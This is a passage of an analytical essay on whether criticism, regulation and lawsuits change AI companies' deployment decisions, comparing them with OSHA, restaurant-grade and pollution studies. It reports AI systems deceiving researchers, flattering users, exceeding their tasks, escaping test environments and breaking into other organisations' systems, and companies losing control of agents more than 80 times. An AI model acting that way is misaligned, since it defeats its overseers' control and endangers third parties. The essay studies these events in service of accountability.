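The most useful evidence would be forecasts that companies record before a launch or a risky test and score afterwards. For example, a company might estimate the chance that a model will reach the internet without permission during a test. If it estimates 1% and the model does so in two of the next 20 tests, the company has almost certainly misjudged the risk, because two or more cases would occur less than 2% of the time if the risk were really 1%. If it had instead estimated 10% and gone ahead without extra safeguards, its estimate would have been about right and it would have knowingly accepted the risk.

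Catastrophes are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored this way, so the forecasts would have to cover smaller events, such as failed safeguards and unauthorised access. Accurate forecasts of small failures wouldn't prove that a company understood the largest dangers. Executives who expected outsiders to read their forecasts might also give whatever number looked best. Separate forecasts from engineers and managers would help, because a gap between the two like the one Feynman found would show that the information existed but hadn't reached the people in charge, or hadn't convinced them.

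The timing of a company's response can also help show whether it misjudged the risk or knowingly accepted it. A company that misjudged the risk would likely change course as soon as it saw the evidence, while one that was indifferent would likely wait until customers, courts or regulators forced it to. OpenAI slowed its work within weeks of the break-in, which looks like the response of a company that had misjudged the risk. But by late August, attorneys general from 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence and Alabama had sent it a subpoena, so it could also have been responding to pressure.

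Another clue is how a company treats risks to itself. If it protects its own secrets carefully but tests models in ways that endanger strangers, it probably doesn't care enough about the strangers. OpenAI's staff complained about both kinds of risk, which counts against pure indifference to strangers but fits either misjudgement or haste. To tell which it was, outsiders would need to know how likely the executives thought a break-in was when they told the two employees that the tests had to go ahead.

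## Whether public criticism changes what companies deploy

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in can't show how much public criticism matters, because bad press, legal inquiries and new evidence of danger came at the same time. Economists have better evidence from other industries, where officials exposed many companies in ways that let researchers compare them with similar companies that weren't exposed.

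### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects less than 1% of workplaces in a year. In May 2009, its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press.

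In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used OSHA's cutoff for publicising penalties as something close to an experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA would normally publicise only the larger penalty. Employers couldn't aim to stay just below the cutoff, because OSHA hadn't announced it. Johnson then looked at what inspectors found at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the penalised one.

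After a press release, those neighbours had 73% fewer violations and also fewer serious accidents. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), gave a deliberately cautious figure of at least 40. The exact number is uncertain, but even 40 inspections would be a large effect for one press release.

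The releases led employers to improve only where unions were strong. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) gives the most likely explanation, which is that bad publicity helps workers make demands and unions help them press those demands. Local news coverage made the releases more effective, but coverage alone was apparently not enough.

OSHA could also enforce the law against the employers it criticised. Every employer it named had been fined for breaking a rule, and a press release may have reminded nearby employers that they could be next. The union result suggests that fear of inspections wasn't the only reason employers responded, but it doesn't rule that out, since a worker's complaint can trigger an inspection.

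### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later, the county voted to require restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring the same restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results in this form.

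In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined inspection scores with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Cities within the county adopted the rule requiring restaurants to display their grades at different times, which helped Jin and Leslie separate its effect from other changes. They concluded that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants that could hide their grades improved almost as much as those that had to show them, perhaps because they expected the rule to reach them soon.

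The best-known finding about restaurant hygiene grades was that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after they were introduced. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted grades, and officials often cited this result. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness was already falling. They applied the original method to nearby counties that had not introduced grades and found the same apparent benefit.

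Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They conceded that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

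Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to show that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors hadn't simply become more generous. Without those figures, it is harder to know how much of the improvement in scores was real. Published safety ratings for AI companies could have the same problem, because a company can often raise its rating more easily than it can make its models safer.

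### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Diners and workers have an obvious reason to punish a company that endangers them. People who live near a chemical plant may never buy anything from it, so pollution is a better test of whether reputational pressure protects people who are neither customers nor workers.

In June 1989 the US government first published figures on the toxic chemicals that individual companies released. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. These losses seemed to show that investors would punish polluters even without a new law.

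Later work on oil refineries weakened that conclusion. All the companies reported on the same day, so other news that day could have moved their shares together. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005) corrected for this and found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices. Refineries did become cleaner, but largely as a by-product of ordinary rules on other pollutants. Where disclosure did help, it was most probably because state and local governments used the figures.

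The economist Jonathan Karpoff and several co-authors have tried to measure how much reputation a company loses when its misconduct becomes public. They start with the fall in the company's market value and subtract its fines, damages and clean-up costs. If the company had published false accounts, they also subtract the amount by which those accounts had inflated its value. They treat the rest as lost reputation, meaning the future profits that investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer it worse terms.

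In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff and co-authors attribute 66.6% of the share value that companies lose over accounting fraud to damaged reputation. If a company's shares lost $100 million in value, about $67 million would be from lost reputation and about $9 million from legal penalties.

Studies of pollution found a very different result. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little or no loss to attribute to reputation. They studied 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and found the fines for 148 of them, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the research by the investment firm Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental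 violations* and again found no significant reputational loss, either in the original cases or in more recent ones.

This is probably because investors who have been cheated can demand better terms or take their money elsewhere, whereas people who breathe polluted air usually have no business with the polluter to withdraw. So in the first section's decision rule, bad publicity raises *s*, the share of the harm that the company bears, mainly when the victims are its customers or partners. Reputational pressure therefore tends to be weakest for harm to everyone else, which companies already have the least reason to prevent.

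A big enough disaster may be an exception. Johnson's draft cites research showing that BP's sales and profit margins fell after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers and polluted the sea. An AI catastrophe would presumably cause at least as much anger, but the prospect of that anger, like the prospect of damages, won't deter an overconfident company.

### The chatbot that flattered its users

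On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it was absurdly flattering. They posted screenshots in which it praised terrible business ideas and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI explained afterwards that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, which probably made the model too eager to please. Its tests before the launch did not measure flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the other results looked good. It promised to treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

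Public criticism, along with OpenAI's own monitoring, was probably the main cause of the reversal, since three days was too short for a court or regulator to act. But this was an unusually easy case. Anyone could see the fault in an ordinary conversation, the people complaining were customers, and OpenAI had a working older version ready to restore.

Public pressure soon had the opposite effect, leading OpenAI to bring back a model with known faults. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said was less flattering. Many users missed the old model's warmth and protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, though it never restored the April update. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, citing low use. By then several families had sued the company over deaths that they blamed partly on the chatbot, so the threat of liability may have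 contributed.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are a harder test because the company gave up more. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it paused some training in August. Over the next three months, OpenAI alternated between caution and new launches.

| Date in 2026 | Caution | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | Announces a pause in some training | |
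| Early September | | Launches GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | Pauses training of its most advanced models | |
| September 21–27 | | Launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| September 28 | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| By November 17 | | Launches GPT-6.2 Astra |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not credit critics for the August pause. According to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, he said that no single event was decisive, but that a series of research findings had shown varying degrees of misalignment while the models' abilities grew faster than researchers had expected.

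Outsiders couldn't easily check this. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, quotes internet users who wondered whether the pause was a marketing exercise, or whether "safety" might become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly. But OpenAI also had good commercial reasons not to slow down. Investors were disappointed that its revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. Altman did say the pause would affect later models and that new ones would still arrive soon, which is what happened.

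Public criticism had intensified by September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that Altman had told staff he was considering a voluntary pause together with rival companies. This followed resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents escaping their test environments. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by delaying a new product, so it is harder to know how much the criticism contributed.

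The wider training pause came nine days later. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge, gives the date as September 20 and links the decision to a model's escape onto the internet that month. This suggests that new evidence of danger was the immediate cause of the pause.

On September 28 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in the company's tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions that went beyond its tasks. The public had never used the model, so nobody outside OpenAI could have complained about these faults. If criticism affected the decision, it was the criticism OpenAI thought might follow a launch.

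OpenAI could also foresee the legal risk. State attorneys general had already told it to preserve evidence about the break-in. If it had launched a model that its own researchers had caught deceiving them, and the model had then done damage, the test results would have helped anyone who sued. Legal risk therefore probably mattered more here than it had with GPT-4o, although none of the evidence separates its effect from that of fear of bad publicity or concern about the model itself.

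The research on reputation also suggests a less encouraging reading of the decision. An agent that opens apps without permission and misreports what it has done would have hurt OpenAI's own customers first, and companies already have a commercial reason to avoid that kind of harm. The decision is therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that served its customers very well but endangered everyone else.

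Experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but did not think it was enough. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said outsiders needed a way to find out how such decisions were made. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", arguing that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

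The gap in OpenAI's releases lasted seven weeks. By November 17 GPT-6.2 Astra was available, and the research group Epoch AI found that it roughly matched the best model from any company. In seven weeks a company could reasonably fix a fault, but it could also just wait for criticism to fade. The important question is whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have comfortably or only narrowly passed the tests that its predecessor failed.

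### Safety scorecards

Some critics try to grade AI companies the way inspectors grade restaurants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D−. No company did better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can't control.

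No company is known to have delayed or changed a launch because of one of these grades. Some may have published more information to improve their grades, but laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to publish much of the same information. It will therefore be hard to tell whether the index caused any future improvement in the grades.

Los Angeles customers saw the grade in the window as they decided where to eat, an inspector had been inside the kitchen, and a restaurant with a better grade was often nearby. By contrast, a business choosing an AI model probably never sees the index. The panel relies largely on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. It grades each company as a whole, so a customer can't use the result to compare two models. When even the best company gets a C+, customers also have no A-graded company to choose.

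The grades also gave little warning of security failures. Seven months after OpenAI and Anthropic ranked highest, both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The index mostly measures a company's policies and openness, which may matter a great deal in the long run but do not show whether its test environments are secure.

### Letters, resignations and a protest

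Johnson's finding about unions suggests that critics will have more influence if a company's own workers can act on the criticism. AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but they have some of the same power because they are scarce.

The clearest success came before ChatGPT, in 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Within about two months Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. No law required any of this, so the staff deserve most of the credit. But other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons. The employees changed what Google deployed for several years but did not stop the Pentagon's deployment,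 much as people who think rivals will replace any company that withdraws would predict.

Staff also won a concession from OpenAI in May 2024. The news site Vox reported that the company had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within about a week, OpenAI released former employees from these agreements. That made it easier for people to speak after they left, as several did in 2026, but it did not change any model.

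Private warnings have a worse record than public criticism. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring in early 2026, and they say the company added no further safeguards. Altman began to talk about a joint slowdown only after the break-in, the resignations and the public warnings. The break-in must have strengthened everyone's arguments, so it would be wrong to conclude that going public caused the change. Still, an executive can ignore an email much more easily than a resignation that is in the news.

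Anthropic faced the most organised campaign in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition assembled by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared in a published statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A few days later, as the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety.

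On November 30 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and investors responded by pushing its share price up 7%. It also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Nolan presents the waiting period as an attempt to address the critics' concerns. Its subject closely matches their demand, but trying a two-week wait is far less restrictive than a ban.

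Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Some of the preparation came before the protest, because Anthropic had been moving technical staff into safety and security work for months. The critics may have affected the timing or the details without being the main cause. They were unusually well placed to do so, since many of Anthropic's employees and former allies share their worries. No law required the delay, although Amodei asked for new laws in the same announcement. Training is due to resume in January at the earliest, so nobody can yet say whether the caution will last.

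### What a clean test would look like

In all of these AI cases, a company faced pressure from critics, lawyers, customers and new evidence in the same direction at roughly the same time, so the effect of criticism is hard to isolate. Jin and Leslie could partly address this problem in Los Angeles because cities there adopted the grades on different dates. AI companies usually launch a model nationwide at once, so differences between state laws are less useful for this purpose. There are also too few frontier developers to compare a group that faced criticism with a group that didn't.

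Researchers could compare individual faults instead. Suppose an outside evaluator finds 200 moderately serious faults in several companies' models and reports all of them privately to the developers. It immediately publishes a random 100, keeps the rest confidential for 90 days, and then tests the models again. The developers knew about every fault, so if they fixed more of the published ones, the publicity was probably the reason.

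If developers fixed 50 of the published faults and 30 of the confidential ones, luck would be a poor explanation, because it would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. With only 10 faults in each group, a result of five against three would mean almost nothing, because luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. A few famous launches are also too small a sample to settle whether public criticism changes what companies deploy.

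The evaluator could report another 100 faults only to a regulator that can impose fines. That would show whether developers respond more to criticism or to the law. The evaluator could also include both faults that endanger customers and faults that endanger other people. If Karpoff's results apply to AI, publicity should speed up repairs much more for the faults that endanger customers.

Such a test would have to exclude the most dangerous faults, because no responsible evaluator would keep quiet about a fault that might kill people. It could also underestimate the effect of criticism, because a developer that expected bad publicity might hurry to fix every fault, including those kept confidential. Similarly, OSHA's press releases had most of their measured effect on employers they didn't name.

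No one can randomise the decision to hold back a flagship model, but a company could tell an auditor its planned launch date and which test results would make it cancel the launch. If OpenAI had done this in August 2026, the auditor could now say whether GPT-6.1 Astra had failed an existing standard or the company had raised its standard after the resignations and the letters from the attorneys general.

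## Whether laws and lawsuits change what companies deploy

A state attorney general can demand documents and take a company to court, so a letter from one carries a threat that a critic's letter doesn't. Governments also use much milder measures on AI companies. The full range goes from promises with no penalty for breaking them, to laws that mainly require disclosure, to orders that take a product off the market.

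### Promises without penalties

On September 29, 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up:

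1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no legal duty. It says laws might eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start".

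All four layers are about checking, and none specifies when a company should hold a model back or prevents it from launching against its auditor's advice. The accord also came too late to explain that month's most cautious decisions. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before, and Anthropic had already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

A study of earlier promises suggests what to expect. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Companies passed 53% of the tests on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

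Companies did best where they had other reasons to act. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. But 11 failed every test on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public safety information with the government.

These scores are only a rough measure of compliance. Wang and colleagues counted non-disclosure as failure, although a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Conversely, some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce them.

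The study also has no comparison group of companies that didn't sign, so it can't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments, which would mean that the White House mostly got companies to promise what they were doing anyway.

Nobody was responsible for monitoring the 2023 commitments. The new accord partly corrects this by calling for an outside auditor. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so the public may learn no more than before.

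### What the new laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that turn some of these promises into duties.

| Law | In force | Companies covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
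| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Test models; reduce serious risks; secure the models; report serious incidents |

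The American laws in the table largely let companies decide whether to launch a model. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The version the governor negotiated dropped this ban and followed California's approach. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

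California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's latest reported quarterly revenue was $6.7 billion, or about $3 million an hour, so a $1 million fine would equal roughly 20 minutes of revenue. In the first section's example, where a launch gains the company $1 billion, the fine would offset only a thousandth of that gain.

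European fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, which is large enough to matter. At OpenAI's recent revenue rate, 3% would be about $800 million. A fine of that size could stop a launch worth $300 million if the company thought it had more than a 37% chance of paying the full fine. But the European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, and nobody knows how readily it will do so.

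Companies may also doubt that the American laws will last. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that tried to limit the states' ability to regulate AI (Dominican Republic Post, *California files lawsuit against OpenAI alleging lack of proper safeguards*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and California is preparing to enforce its own laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this work, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

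### A law that holds companies to their own words

SB 53 lets each company write most of the standard it must meet, and this caused a dispute within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "High". The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop the model from acting on its own against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI hadn't added them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods.

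OpenAI kept selling the model, and no fine under SB 53 is publicly known. The dispute was over what OpenAI meant by a sentence in its own framework, and the risk of being fined for breaking a framework gives companies a reason to write vaguer ones.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x". A later version kept "substantially" but dropped the number, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

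Readers often couldn't have learned of such changes from the company's own explanation. In 30% of cases the explanation didn't mention the change, and in another 34% it mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. Companies failed to identify 60% of their changes in the three revisions from before the law took effect, and 67% in the five from afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to conclude that the law made companies less open, but they give no sign that it helped. Zhu thinks the law requires the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

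The law may not have made frameworks weaker either. The share of changes that weakened a commitment was 78% before January 2026 and 72% after. Language models did most of the first coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who judged the cases. A company can also weaken its written commitments without weakening its practices.

The duties on internal deployment are harder to judge from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that SB 53 requires frameworks to cover a company's own use of its models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to send confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from that use. It argues that companies have little incentive to mislead in these reports, because the written record could be used against them later.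 That seems right about deliberate lies, but that risk does little to prevent honest overconfidence, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the models.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves a gap. It covers a company's loss of control over a model if that causes death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it met another part of the definition, for instance because the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

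### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California became the first state to sue over the attack. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes much older than frontier AI. Bonta argues that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by breaking its own internal policies and by misleading the public with promises of secure test environments and constant oversight that it didn't provide. He also argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a doctrine courts have traditionally used against pollution, blocked roads and other conditions that harm a whole community.

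The nuisance claim could help where victims are unlikely to sue, because a state can sue on behalf of everyone the company endangered. OpenAI's lawyers may answer that a nuisance has to be a continuing condition, and that the company has since improved its safeguards. Bonta will probably reply by pointing to the number of incidents, because OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

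*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants an injunction against the unfair practices, the return of money lost by people and organisations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If each misleading message to a customer were one, the total could run to hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

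An injunction could affect deployment more directly than a fine. A judge might, for example, forbid OpenAI from testing models with dangerous hacking abilities until an outside expert approved the test environment. OpenAI would have to comply even if it disagreed about the risk.

OpenAI says it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also complains that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, but that is a better reason to investigate them too than to conclude that OpenAI took enough care.

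The suit has not yet visibly changed a launch. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by the following day. But the investigation has made public the figure of 80 losses of control. Bonta says the company still refused to describe all the incidents and answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. A court can order OpenAI to hand over more, so outsiders may learn a lot from the case even if California loses.

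Florida asked for more drastic remedies when it sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit makes ten claims, including negligence and strict liability, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. The risk of having to pay personally gives a chief executive a reason for caution that a fine on the company doesn't.

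On November 12 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law that California used. They want to halt further development altogether, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Much of their case comes from the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Unlike the attorney general, the groups must show that they lost money or property, an obstacle that private plaintiffs under this law have faced since 2004.

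### Changes made before an order, and after one

The clearest changes in deployment so far have come from cases about chatbots and images, and companies made most of those changes before any court had ruled.

| Change | What came before it | Had an authority ordered anything? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws ChatGPT from Italy, March 2023 | An order from the data protection authority | Yes |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT, September 2025 | A suit by the parents of a teenager who died | No |
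| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Suits by several families and a federal inquiry | No |
| X limits Grok's image tools to paying users, January 9, 2026 | Demands from several regulators | No |
| X blocks edits that undress real people, January 14, 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok | Yes, but only in those countries |

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and other families later sued too. The company tried a separate model for teenagers, but the criticism continued. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the Florida case. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. It settled with several families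 in January 2026.

The restriction was a real change in deployment, because it took a popular product away from a whole group of users. No court had required it, but it seems unlikely that the company would have acted so soon without the lawsuits. Kentucky's suit can't have contributed, because the state filed it later, in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes it as the first state action against a chatbot and reports that some companies had begun to change their practices in case of an investigation.

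OpenAI reacted even faster. Parents sued it in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son towards suicide, and the company announced parental controls within weeks. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that by late September California Attorney General Rob Bonta was "encouraged" by what the company had done. The lawsuit was not the only cause, since OpenAI was also responding to bad publicity.

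In the Grok case, it is a little easier to tell the effects of pressure from the effects of orders. Around the new year, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children and posted them on the social network X. India and the European Commission demanded answers. On January 9 X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying customers, who could still make such pictures, so X was arguably making money from the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on January 12 the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Two days later X said it would stop all users, including paying customers, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

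X offered a weak concession while regulators were asking questions, and a much stronger one after two countries had cut off access and a third had started a case that could end in a large fine. This timing suggests that government action influenced X but doesn't prove it, because public anger was also growing during those five days. Even after the second restriction, Grok made sexualised pictures in most of the tests Reuters reporters ran over the next few weeks, even when they told it that the people shown hadn't agreed.

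The Italian case is the clearest example of a regulator changing what a company deploys, because the order came before the change. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later without replacing the model, but added clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

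In all of these cases, an identifiable person was hurt or had their rights infringed, and the harm was easy to describe to a judge. Most of the remedies also cost the company little, since they restricted a feature or a group of users and left the company free to sell its best model. These cases show that the law can change deployment, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop a very profitable launch because of a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

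### How a weak safety rule could make things worse

Some people who doubt that the new laws will do much also argue that weak rules do harm. The most precise version of this argument is a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In it, a generalist company builds a general-purpose AI model and decides how much to invest in its performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that makes software for hospitals, then adapts the AI model, improves it further if that is profitable, and sells the result. The two companies share the revenue, but each pays for its own work.

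A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist's model, for the finished product, or for both. If it regulates only the finished product, the generalist can do less safety work, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference to reach the minimum.

A simplified example that ignores performance shows how this can reduce safety overall. Each point of safety adds $2 million to revenue, which the companies split equally. A company that contributes *n* points pays $0.1 million × *n*². Without regulation, each company stops at five points, because a sixth would cost it $1.1 million and earn it only $1 million.

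| Rule | Generalist's points | Specialist's points | Total safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $7.5m | $7.5m |
| Finished product must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | $8.0m | $1.6m |
| Generalist's model must reach 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | $7.4m | $8.5m |
| Generalist's model must reach 6 and finished product 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | $8.4m | $8.4m |

Without a minimum, the companies would have brought the product's safety to ten. A minimum of eight lowers it to eight, because the generalist can do nothing and still be sure the product will reach that level. The generalist loses some revenue but saves all of its safety costs, which leaves it $0.5 million better off. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it accepts this.

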